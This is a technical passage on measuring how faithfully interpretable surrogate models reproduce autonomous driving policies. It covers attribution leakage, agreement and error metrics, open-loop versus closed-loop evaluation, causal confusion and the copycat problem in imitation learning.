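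To get training sentences, the researchers collected the BDD-X dataset, which covers 77 hours of human driving in 6,984 videos. Annotators imagined they were driving instructors and wrote down what the driver did and why.

The researchers compared three versions of the sentence-writing network, all of which received the driving network's predicted acceleration and change of course:

- With strong alignment, the network uses the driving network's attention directly. It receives image features that this attention has already weighted.
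- With weak alignment, it has its own attention map, and a penalty pulls that map towards the driving network's.
- The rationalising baseline also has its own attention map, but without the penalty. It is free to justify the action with anything in the picture.

The penalty for weak alignment is

λ Σₜ Σᵢ αᵢₜ (log αᵢₜ − log βᵢₜ),

where αᵢₜ is the driving network's attention to region i at time t, and βᵢₜ is the sentence-writing network's. It is large when the driving network attends strongly to a region that the other network neglects.

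The researchers scored the explanations with CIDEr-D, which measures how closely a generated sentence resembles the human one. People also judged explanations for 250 video clips. The "sparse" column covers driving networks trained to concentrate their attention on fewer regions. The human judges saw explanations from this setting for the two aligned versions.

| Version | CIDEr-D | CIDEr-D, sparse attention | Judged correct |
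|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalising baseline | 62.0 | not reported | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 62.2 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 64.2 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

The best aligned version beat the baseline by 7.5 points, but only 2.2 of those points come from a like-for-like comparison. The rest came with sparse attention, and the researchers did not report a baseline result with sparse attention. Sparse attention also changes the policy, raising the driving network's average acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s², so an engineer who has to explain a finished policy can't use it.

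The versions differed even less in the human judgements. Weak alignment was ahead of the baseline by five clips out of 250, and strong alignment was behind it by four. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment did worse because a driving network also attends to places where something important, such as a stop sign, could be, and this may interfere with the network that writes the sentence.

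More seriously, neither measure tests whether an explanation is true of the policy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reference sentences are annotators' guesses about human drivers. No annotator would write that a driver braked for a shadow, so if a policy did, a network trained on these sentences would probably attribute the braking to traffic or a red light.

One of the researchers' examples shows the benefit they hoped for. The driving network attended to a car in front, and the aligned versions' explanations described this car as moving slowly. The baseline's explanation omitted it and described the car as turning right. But Kim and colleagues did not apply Kim and Canny's filter for irrelevant regions, which they left to future work, so it is unclear whether the car in front affected the driving network's output.

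### Maps that give away the answer

The engineer can also give the observer the policy's map together with the image, for example as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. The map shows the observer where to look, so a smaller network may be enough. However, if she computes the map for the action the policy chose, the map can leak that action to the observer. This can happen just because of how the map is calculated, without two networks developing a code during training as they did in L2X.

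Suppose the scores are Shapley values or come from Integrated Gradients, with a baseline image for which the policy steers straight ahead. Scores from either method add up to the difference between the policy's outputs for the real image and the baseline. Here, that difference is the steering angle. The table gives the scores for three frames, with positive numbers meaning left.

| Frame | Bend | Parked car | Shadow | Policy's steering |
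|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8° | +2° | 0° | +10° |
| 2 | 0° | +3° | −1° | +2° |
| 3 | −5° | +2° | −1° | −4° |

An observer that ignores the image and adds up the attribution scores has no error on these or any other frames. It would fit any other steering policy just as well, because it has only learned to add. To use it to predict how the car would steer in frame 3 without the shadow, the engineer needs a new attribution map, and to get one she has to run the policy on the altered frame, which already tells her how the car would steer.

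Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 would hide the total but might not stop the leak. If maps for left turns usually highlight the left edge of the road, the observer can infer the direction from the position of the bright area. The other uses of attribution are less likely to leak the action. A ranking of features is the same for every frame, so it can't reveal the action in any one of them. An observer trained to match the policy's maps receives only the image after training.

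To check for leakage, the engineer can train one observer on the maps alone and another on the images alone. The map-only observer may do fairly well for legitimate reasons, since a map that highlights brake lights suggests that the policy is braking. But if it fits as well as the observer trained on both inputs, and the image-only observer fits much worse, the good fit comes from the maps.

She can also shuffle the maps between frames. If she pairs the image from frame 1 with the map from frame 3, the adding observer steers 4 degrees to the right on a road that bends left. A more precise test is to swap maps only between frames where the policy chose the same angle. If the observer's error doesn't change, the observer is probably using the maps only to infer the policy's steering angle.

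The strictest control is to withhold the attribution maps at test time. However, an observer that has always received a map may fail simply because a blank one is unfamiliar. To avoid this, a researcher can leave the map out of some training frames or use the maps only in the loss.

### Withholding explanations at test time

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) turns this control into a general measure of how useful an explanation is. One student learns from a teacher's outputs, and another learns from the same outputs plus the teacher's explanations. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without explanations, and the difference in their accuracy is the value of the explanations. All the experiments use language tasks, so the results may not carry over to driving.

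In the main experiment, the teacher classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation marked the 10% of words with the highest attribution scores. Some students learned to direct their attention to the marked words. Others learned a second task, predicting which words were marked.

The researchers included a deliberately leaky explanation, which marked the first 10% of the words if the teacher's answer was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. A student could use it to get every answer right if explanations were available at test time, but it was harmful if they were not. For one type of student, trained on 1,000 reviews with explanations directing its attention, the leaky explanation lowered accuracy to 82.8%, from 91.5% when trained without explanations. Integrated Gradients raised accuracy to 92.6%, and the teacher's own attention weights to 93.9%.

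Attention weights ranked near the top for a student that learns by adjusting its attention, where they might seem to have an unfair advantage. They also ranked near the top for a student with no attention mechanism, which learned by predicting the marked words.

Pruthi and colleagues point out that an explanation that passed on all the teacher's weights would get a perfect score on this measure without helping anyone understand the teacher. Milli and colleagues' result shows that full gradients can come close to doing this, so Pruthi and colleagues only allow explanations in a form that people can read.

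Explanations may not help people even when they are readable. The researchers asked 30 crowdworkers to study 40 reviews with explanations and then predict the teacher's answers for 20 reviews without explanations. Average accuracy was 69% for those who had seen attention weights, 68% for those who had seen explanations from LIME (another attribution method), and 75% for those who had seen randomly marked words. None of these differences was statistically significant.

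Other tests show the explanation during prediction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares the two approaches on question answering, another language task. In its judge-based test, a language model receives a question, the target model's answer and sometimes an explanation, then predicts how the target model will answer a second question about the same passage. In its student-teacher test, a small model trains on the target's answers, with or without the target's explanations, and later receives only the passage and a new question.

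Attributions helped in only one of the two tests. Explanations that quoted the most influential sentence of the passage raised the judge's rate of exact matches by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the target model, but changed the students' rate by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning by the target model helped in both tests, raising the judge's rate by 18.4 to 24.0 points and the students' by 15.3 points for one target model and 3.3 for another.

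Part of the judge's improvement probably has little to do with the target model's reasons. The prompts Hong and Roth print do not include the passage, so a quoted sentence also gives the judge facts it would otherwise lack. For the target model Llama, even random sentences raised the rate by 4.5 points, while the most influential ones raised it by 16.9. Llama's reasoning also helped the judge predict the answers of two other models, by 16.3 and 20.1 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself.

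This suggests another control for driving, in which the engineer trains an observer with attribution maps from a different driving policy. If those maps improve the fit almost as much as the maps from the policy she is investigating, most of what the observer gains from the investigated policy's maps is information about roads in general rather than about that policy.

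## Measuring how well the observer fits

An engineer can compare an observer with the policy on each frame of recorded drives, or let the observer drive and see how it does. An observer can do well on one measure of fit and badly on another.

### Agreement on actions

For a policy that chooses between manoeuvres, the simplest measure is agreement, the share of frames in which the observer g and the policy π choose the same one:

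agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) = π(xᵢ)],

where n is the number of frames and 1[…] equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

An observer can agree with the policy on most frames without having learned anything. If the policy goes straight in 9,200 of 10,000 frames, turns left in 400 and turns right in 400, an observer that always predicts "straight" agrees with it 92% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

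κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the observer chose its actions at the same rates but ignored the scene. For the observer that always predicts "straight", both are 0.92, so kappa is 0. An observer that agrees in 95% of frames and uses each action as often as the policy does has a p_e of 0.92² + 0.04² + 0.04² = 0.8496, which gives a kappa of about 0.67. This observer has learned a good deal, though its agreement is only three percentage points higher than that of the useless observer that always predicts "straight".

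Kappa still doesn't show where the mistakes are. Both observers in this table agree with the policy in 95% of frames, match its action frequencies and have a kappa of 0.67.

| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the policy goes straight | 97.3% | 100% |
| Agreement when the policy turns | 68.8% | 37.5% |
| Frames with a turn in the wrong direction | 0 | 500 |

Observer A misses some turns and predicts turns that the policy does not make. Observer B recognises every turn but usually gets the direction wrong. Kappa weights these mistakes equally.

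Very rare actions hardly affect kappa. If the policy also brakes for no reason in ten of the 10,000 frames, an observer that misses all ten and gets everything else right has a kappa of 0.99. The engineer should therefore report agreement separately for each manoeuvre and for rare states where a mistake would have serious consequences. VIPER's weights can help find those states, although they may miss the phantom braking. She should count events as well as frames, because at ten frames a second those ten frames could all come from one second of braking.

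Agreement also ignores how confident the policy and the observer are. If both output probabilities, the engineer can average the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the frames:

D_KL(π ‖ g) = Σ_a π(a|x) log [ π(a|x) / g(a|x) ].

Suppose the only options are braking and holding speed. If the policy gives braking a probability of 51% and the observer gives it 49%, they choose different actions, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the policy gives holding speed 99% and the observer gives it 51%, they choose the same action, but the divergence is 0.62. Calculating the divergence requires the policy's probabilities, which a log of commands does not contain. The divergence is also infinite if the observer gives zero probability to an action the policy might take, which can easily happen with a decision tree. And because it is an average, ordinary frames can still outweigh the rare ones.

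### Errors in steering and planned paths

For steering angles, the engineer can average either the squared error used in training, (g(x) − π(x))², or the absolute error, |g(x) − π(x)|, over the test frames. The squared error gives more weight to large mistakes. Neither measure accounts for the direction or order of the errors. An observer that alternates between steering one degree too far left and one degree too far right has the same average error as one that always steers one degree too far left. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that alternating errors may only make a car wobble, while a lasting bias ends in a crash.

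R-squared compares the squared error with the variation in the policy's own output:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (π(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (π(xᵢ) − π̄)²,

where π̄ is the policy's average output. A perfect observer scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The score depends heavily on the road. If the observer's typical error is one degree, R² is 0.99 on a winding road where the policy's steering has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, but 0 on a straight highway where it has a standard deviation of one degree.

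A surrogate model can also have a high R² but miss what makes the original model better than a simple one. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained on those costs scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored only 0.67.

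The surrogate probably also copied some of the network's errors. If those errors had no linear trend, the best linear fit to the network would be the same as the best linear fit to the data, and it would have scored about 0.78. For an observer, copying the policy's errors is desirable. But the missing 8% of the variation matters in driving too. If a policy is better than a simple lane-following rule because it slows down before blind junctions, that habit may account for very little of the variation in its speed.

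Eshbaugh also used house prices to test fit on unfamiliar data. He trained a network and its surrogate on areas with middle incomes, where the surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65. R² was about the same in the richest areas but fell to 0.29 in the poorest. An observer trained on ordinary traffic could also keep its fit in some new conditions and lose it in others, so the engineer has to measure fit in each condition separately.

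For a planned trajectory, the displacement loss from training also serves as a measure of fit, usually called the average displacement error:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖g_t(x) − π_t(x)‖,

where g_t(x) and π_t(x) are the planned positions at future moment t. The final displacement error uses only the last position. Neither measure takes account of what is around the car. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of merging into the left or the right lane. Both plans can be equally far from the recorded path, although one of them hits a vehicle in the next lane.

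### Closed-loop return

All the measures so far can use recorded frames. To measure closed-loop return, the engineer lets the observer drive in a simulator, adds up its reward, and divides the average by the policy's:

relative return = J(g) / J(π).

Measuring the reward the observer earns when it drives exposes errors that build up during a drive. But this measures how well the observer drives, and two models can earn the same reward while driving differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, earning the same perfect return as the network. The network applied smooth forces, but the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right. The return did not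 reflect this difference because the reward was one point for every step with the pole upright.

If the engineer can query the policy, she can also measure agreement on the frames the observer reaches, which DAgger collects anyway. This tests the observer on the results of its own actions but still compares it with the policy.

### How weakly recorded error predicts driving

Codevilla and colleagues studied whether errors on recorded frames predict how well a model drives. They trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, an urban traffic simulator, to imitate an automated expert that knew the map and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. Each network was in effect an observer of that expert, which kept control of the throttle and brake. They measured each network's steering errors on recorded drives and then let it attempt 25 trips.

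The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the share of trips completed, in a town and weather absent from the training data. A value of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Frames used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Front camera, with disturbances added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Front and side cameras | 0.77 |
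| Absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Errors between left, straight and right | Front camera | 0.65 |
| Share of frames with a large error relative to the expert's steering angle | Front camera | 0.64 |

These figures leave out the half of the models that did worst on each recorded measure. Narrowing the range tends to weaken a correlation, so the figures might be higher across all the models. Even so, the choice of frames made a large difference. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right, giving views like those from a car that has strayed off course. An engineer who can query the policy should include such views when measuring fit.

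Adding up errors over several frames, which should expose a lasting bias, did not improve the correlation. Giving more weight to errors at high speed did not improve it either.

Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar errors on recorded frames. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The network that crashed had made a large but brief error in a turn, which barely affected its average error.

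Results from real dashcam video support reporting fit separately for each manoeuvre. The researchers compared three existing networks that predict whether a human driver will go straight, stop, or turn left or right. The best and worst networks were about 5 percentage points apart overall (83.3% against 78.0%) and almost equal on straight driving, but about 18 points apart on turns (50.7% against 32.4%).

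Later studies found the same problem in harder conditions. Aich and colleagues tested 82 models on 36 longer CARLA routes and scored them by how much of each route they completed, with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The last two measures in the table above had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with these scores, and the best existing measure reached about 0.61. Aich and colleagues raised this to 0.69 by giving more weight to frames where a model was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its output varied. They also optimised their measure's adjustable weights, which may have inflated the correlation.

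*NuPlan* (2021) introduced the first public benchmark on real driving data with closed-loop tests of planners. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) uses this benchmark to give an example of how scores on recorded data and scores in closed-loop tests can differ. A rule-based planner scored poorly on recorded data because it kept to the centre of the lane and the human driver had not. When a learned planner controlled the car, it began to extrapolate its own errors within half a second and eventually drove off the road.

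*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from Waymo. Within one family of network architectures, error on recorded data predicted closed-loop failures quite regularly as the researchers added data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different architectures, so an engineer who uses recorded error to choose between a decision tree and a neural network could pick the wrong one.

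Newer benchmarks such as NAVSIM score a planned path for collisions and progress in a short simulation where other road users do not react. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), these scores can predict closed-loop driving better than displacement errors, but they still rank some planners incorrectly.

Most of this research is about whether a model drives well, not whether it drives like a particular policy, but it still matters for observers. If a model can have a low error on recorded frames and still crash on every trip, a low error is weak evidence that the model would drive like a policy that rarely crashes.

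### Copies that fail to match despite enough capacity

An observer can fit badly even when it is large enough to copy the policy perfectly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained student image classifiers to copy teacher classifiers with the same architecture. The students fit badly even though they could, in principle, have ended up with the same weights as their teachers.

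With a small network and enough images of handwritten digits, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. With a deeper network and photographs of 100 kinds of object, agreement stayed far below that, even when the researchers added artificial images to the training set. When the training set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it had not copied the teacher exactly.

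Stanton and colleagues considered whether the training images were too few or too similar to determine how the student should behave elsewhere. They concluded that a key problem was the training process, because the students did not fully match their teachers even on the training images. The engineer can check for the same problem by measuring the observer's fit on the training frames as well as on held-out routes. If the observer fits both badly, more recordings alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

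An earlier study, *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), attributed poor imitation to the students' limited capacity, since small students matched the largest teachers least closely. The two findings are compatible, because a student can be too small to copy its teacher, but making it larger does not guarantee a match.

Access to the policy's internals may help the observer fit better. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, found that image classifiers trained to match a teacher's internal features matched its output probabilities more closely than those trained on the outputs themselves. Student and teacher predicted the same class on about the same share of images for every pair of networks, whether or not copying had made the student more accurate.

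### Recent figures from games and power grids

Several studies from 2026 report how well readable observers fit reinforcement-learning policies, but none of these policies drives a car. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER, a 2025 method that fits a simple model to states near the boundary between two actions. The extended version labels each of these states with the policy's action. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, it produced only 36 training states, one for each pair of actions. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) describes a later method that trains the observer on every state in the policy's recorded games.

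In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 larger trees to copy a policy that chooses among 219 ways of reconfiguring a simulated power grid.

| Study and task | Observer | Agreement | Return compared with the policy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Zhao, Ms. Pac-Man | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Noticeably lower |
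| Qian and Zhao, Road Runner | Decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly higher |
| Qian and colleagues, moon landing | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Qian and colleagues, moon landing | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds, power grid | Decision tree | 78.3% | 123.3% |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds, power grid | Random forest | 63.3% | 123.2% |

Agreement is a poor predictor of return in these results. In the moon-landing task, the tree agreed with the policy more often than logistic regression did but earned less than a quarter as much return. Logistic regression earned almost twice the policy's return, so it must have acted differently from the policy. Qian and colleagues treat return as their main measure and agreement as secondary. Like VIPER's weighting, that ranking is better suited to building a replacement controller than to explaining the policy.

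Among the power-grid observers, the tree and the forest also earned almost the same return, although their agreement with the policy differed by 15 points. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that contradictory training data hurt the forest. For each state, they recorded three actions sampled from the policy's probabilities, so the same state could be labeled with different actions.

The tree's 78.3% agreement with the policy is also hard to interpret. Agreement rose to 99.9% when the researchers accepted a match within the top three actions, but one of the tree's 100 leaves covers 89.6% of the samples and always predicts the same action. The researchers do not report how often always predicting that action would match the policy, so it is unclear how much the other 99 leaves add.

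### Baselines

The simplest baseline is a constant observer, which always predicts the policy's most common action or its average steering angle. Qian and colleagues recorded one Ms. Pac-Man policy that took the same action in all 173,506 states. No observer could beat the constant one, and every observer matched the policy trivially, so the researchers set the result aside.

Another useful baseline is an observer that receives the car's speed and recent motion but no camera images. Aich and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which a model without vision was competitive on a leaderboard that used recorded data. A car's motion usually changes little from one moment to the next, so an observer can predict many of the policy's actions without information about the scene.

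For comparison, the engineer also needs a model trained on human driving instead of on the policy. Competent drivers drive much the same way on most roads, so this model may agree with the policy quite often without having learned anything about it. Stanton and colleagues give an example with two image classifiers. If one is right on 75% of images and the other on 95%, they must agree on at least 70%, even if neither was trained to copy the other. Suppose the observer agrees with the driving policy in 95% of frames and the human-trained model agrees in 94%. Then only one percentage point of the observer's fit reflects anything specific to the policy. The phantom braking frames are especially informative, because a model of human driving should fail to predict that the policy brakes in them.

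Stanton and colleagues use a stricter control in which they train a second student in the same way on a different teacher. For driving, the engineer could train a second observer on another manufacturer's policy and measure how well it predicts the policy she is investigating. If it does as well as the original observer, the original has learned only how cars generally drive.

To estimate an upper limit on agreement, the engineer can train a network with the policy's own architecture from scratch on the policy's outputs. If this copy agrees with the policy in 97% of frames and a decision tree agrees in 95%, using the readable model lowers agreement by about two points. The other three points of disagreement come from the data or the training process. This is only a practical ceiling, since a simpler model can sometimes fit better, as the power-grid tree fit better than the forest. If the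 engineer doesn't know the policy's architecture, she would have to use a large standard network instead.

A policy that chooses at random has a lower ceiling on agreement. If it swerves left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time in the same scene, two runs will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Here the engineer should compare probabilities instead of single actions.

She should also run the retrained copy on the phantom braking frames. If it fits the policy well elsewhere but not on these frames, the recordings probably contain too few examples of phantom braking, and a larger observer is unlikely to help.

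## Why a good fit does not show that the reasons are the same

An observer that passes every check on its fit, and even predicts the phantom braking frames, could still be reproducing the policy's outputs for different reasons. If a shadow and a low sun always occur together in those frames, measuring the fit more precisely won't show which of them the policy responds to.

### Four grades of sameness

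Someone who claims that an observer captures a policy's reasoning could mean any of four things:

1. The two models give the same outputs on ordinary driving data.
2. They give the same outputs under interventions, which are deliberate changes to one factor, such as taking a shadow off the road. Another name for this is counterfactual agreement.
3. They have the same attributions, so the same scoring method gives the same scores for both.
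4. They have the same internal causal structure. Both work out the same intermediate quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and use them in the same way.

Matching outputs on ordinary data is too weak a standard, because an observer can meet it by mimicking the policy without sharing its reasons. Matching attributions can also mislead. In the earlier example, where shadow or glare alone causes full braking, each gets a removal score of zero in a frame that has both, because the other still triggers the brakes. An observer that always brakes fully would get the same scores. But if both the shadow and the glare are removed, the policy stops braking while the observer keeps braking.

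Requiring the observer to have the same internal structure as the policy is too strict. A tree with 15 leaves can't have the structure of a network with millions of weights, and an observer that did have it would be as hard to read as the policy.

Counterfactual agreement is the most reasonable meaning of "captures the policy's reasoning". The engineer's questions about the braking car, such as whether it would have held its speed without the shadow, are all about how the output depends on the input. She has to say which factors she changed and in what range of scenes, because agreement under one kind of change doesn't guarantee agreement under another. For example, a policy might judge distance by how large the car ahead looks, while the observer uses radar. The two would agree whenever an ordinary car moved closer or further away, but not when the vehicle ahead was unusually small.

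Internal structure matters more if she wants to repair the network, since she then has to know which part of it to change.

### Two observers of a braking policy

A policy might brake whenever the gap to the car ahead is under 20 m and ignore that car's brake lights. The engineer, who doesn't know this, has 1,000 recorded frames, and the gap is under 20 m in 200 of them. The brake lights of the car ahead are on in 190 of these 200 frames and in 10 of the other 800.

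Observer A uses the gap but sets the threshold at 22 m. It brakes in 30 frames where the gap is between 20 and 22 m and the policy holds its speed, so it agrees with the policy in 97% of frames. Observer B brakes whenever the lights are on. It fails to brake in the 10 close frames with the lights off and brakes needlessly in the 10 distant frames with the lights on, so it agrees with the policy in 98% of frames.

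The engineer then edits the brake lights and runs all three models again. The policy's outputs stay the same.

| Frames | Agreement of A (gap) | Agreement of B (lights) |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 97% | 98% |
| Lights switched off in the 200 close frames | 97% | 79% |
| Lights switched on in the 800 other frames | 97% | 19% |

Observer B fit the policy better but relied on the wrong reason. Correcting for chance would not have exposed this, because B also has the higher Cohen's kappa (0.94 against 0.91). More recordings of the same kind would not have exposed it either, because B would still be right in 98 frames out of 100.

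Observer A also makes mistakes. If the engineer places the car in front 21 m away, A brakes and the policy doesn't. But A has the wrong threshold, an error she can find and correct, while B is wrong about what the policy responds to.

The original log does contain a clue, because B disagrees with the policy in all 20 frames where the gap and the lights point to different actions. An engineer who already suspected the lights could look at those frames separately. If the lights had matched the gap perfectly, there would be no such frames.

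### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Researchers who train driving policies by imitation know this problem well, because it makes their cars drive badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns from images of both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict the recorded braking from the light. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network itself brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better, because it has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

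De Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on two control tasks and three Atari games. The networks in each pair had the same architecture and demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out data. When they acted for themselves, the ones with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra symbol had lower error on held-out data but scored worse in play.

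The researchers added that clue on purpose, but they also cite driving results where such a clue was already in the data. Wang and colleagues had trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with or without a record of the car's past positions. The network with the record predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied widely, but this network also did worse on the other two driving measures.

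An observer is an imitator whose expert is the policy, so it can make the same mistake. The mistake may also be harder to notice, because an observer that only explains recorded frames never drives and can't crash or fail to start moving as a confused imitator does.

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that treats each input as either a cause of the expert's actions or irrelevant. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of causes, or 16,384 for 14 inputs. They train one network to imitate the expert under all of these combinations by blanking out a random selection of inputs each time. To find the right combination, they either ask the expert what to do in states where the combinations lead to different actions, or let the network act under different combinations and compare the rewards.

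Asking the expert is the only method that makes sense for an observer, because comparing rewards favours whichever combination of inputs produces the best driving. If the policy brakes for shadows, comparing rewards would tend to select an observer that ignores them. Asking the expert worked on the two control tasks but not on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward, but this matters less for an observer, which is meant to agree with the expert. They had not yet tried the remedy on realistic driving.

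*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither an expert to question nor a reward. The researchers vary the state in which the system starts and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the imitator. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control systems. An engineer with only a log can't choose how each drive starts.

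### Copying the previous action

Drivers usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so an imitator can score well by repeating the driver's last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. In their example, a car waits at a red light and moves off when the light turns green. An imitator that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only in the frame where the driver switches from brake to throttle, which is one error in 600 frames for a one-minute recording at ten frames a second. If the imitator drove the car itself, it would keep repeating its own braking and never move off.

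They looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks. In each one, the imitator's next action was easier to predict from its previous nine actions than the expert's was, which suggests that the imitators were repeating themselves. They then trained imitators to discard surplus information about the previous action. In a hopping-robot task, one of these imitators had more than ten times the ordinary imitator's squared error on held-out data (0.00948 against 0.00089), yet it earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293).

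*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in the CARLA driving simulator, called the "inertia problem". In the training data, a car that has stopped, for example at a red light, almost always stays still in the next frame. The imitator therefore associates low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again.

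Removing speed and past actions from the observer's inputs may not prevent this. According to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), imitators commonly infer past actions from a sequence of images.

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, tested for copying with an intervention. Their CARLA imitator received the current image and six earlier ones. They took scenes where the car was moving and the imitator chose to keep going, then replaced each earlier image with the current one, which made the car seem to be standing still. The road ahead was the same, but the imitator now chose to stop in 40.9% of cases. A network they had designed to avoid copying chose to stop in 16.2%.

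The imitator that copied still drove better than one that received only the current image. In regular traffic in the training town, it completed 67.1 trips on average, compared with 37.6. Earlier images show how other vehicles are moving, and here that information seems to have helped more than the copying hurt. Good driving therefore does not prove that an imitator has avoided the shortcut.

The driving policy may itself be a copycat that repeats its previous action, particularly if its makers trained it on human driving. Suppose a shadow triggers the braking and the policy then keeps braking for two more seconds because it was already braking. A faithful observer has to copy the previous action during those two seconds. An observer that attributes all of the braking to the shadow would give a more sensible but false explanation.

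Evidence from newer planners is less direct. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) gave the car new destinations in recorded scenes from Waymo's dataset, such as a left turn where the recorded car had gone straight. An imitation-trained planner reached its destination in 51.0% of the original scenes and 20.6% of the extended set. However, the planner's inputs were past movements and the map, neither of which showed that the destination had changed. When the researchers chose whichever of its proposed paths ended nearest the destination, it succeeded in 30.8% of cases. That is a fairer test, though some of the new destinations may have been harder to reach.

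*CausalVAD* (2026) still describes causal confusion as a recognised challenge for driving models that learn from data. Adding language has not clearly solved it. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested 13 models, ten of them built to drive and reason in words. Given a counterfactual premise about the scene, most models either overreacted or kept the path they had planned for the original scene. How well a model answered questions about causes was not significantly related to how well it acted. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that better driving scores from models with language could come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts in the language, and that standard driving metrics can't distinguish the two.

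### Language models that agree for different reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured several kinds of agreement between language models to learn when an open model, whose internals anyone can inspect, can stand in for a closed one. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model leaned towards yes or no. To get attributions, they deleted one sentence or word of the prompt at a time and measured how far the answer shifted. For open models that they could run themselves, they also compared what happened inside the models.

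The table gives the median agreement between pairs of models as a squared correlation.

| What they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answers | 0.718 |
| Attributions, deleting sentences | 0.451 |
| Attributions, deleting words | 0.168 |
| Attention to each part of the prompt | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change after deleting a sentence | 0.843 |
| How far that change pointed towards yes or no | 0.201 |

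The models attended to much the same parts of the prompt, but their attention barely predicted which parts affected the answer. The median squared correlation between one model's average attention and another's attributions was 0.002. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that neither similar predictions nor similar internal mechanisms implies similar attributions.

Much of the agreement on answers, however, came from both models answering correctly. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, agreement on answers fell to 0.498, close to the 0.428 for attributions. Among the subset of these questions that both models got right, attributions agreed more than answers did (0.559 against 0.214). Driving policies can also agree because both are competent, since any two competent policies stop at red lights.

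The result for mechanisms is also limited to partial measures, such as attention. Two models with exactly the same internal causal structure would respond identically to every deletion, so their attributions would have to match. But the study shows that two models can look alike on a partial measure and still differ in what drives their answers. An engineer should therefore be cautious about relying on a resemblance between an observer's attention map and the policy's.

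None of these language models was trained to copy another. An observer trained to copy a policy might match the policy's attributions more closely, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' image classifiers did when trained on their teacher's explanation maps. But the language-model study gives no reason to assume a match without measuring it.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

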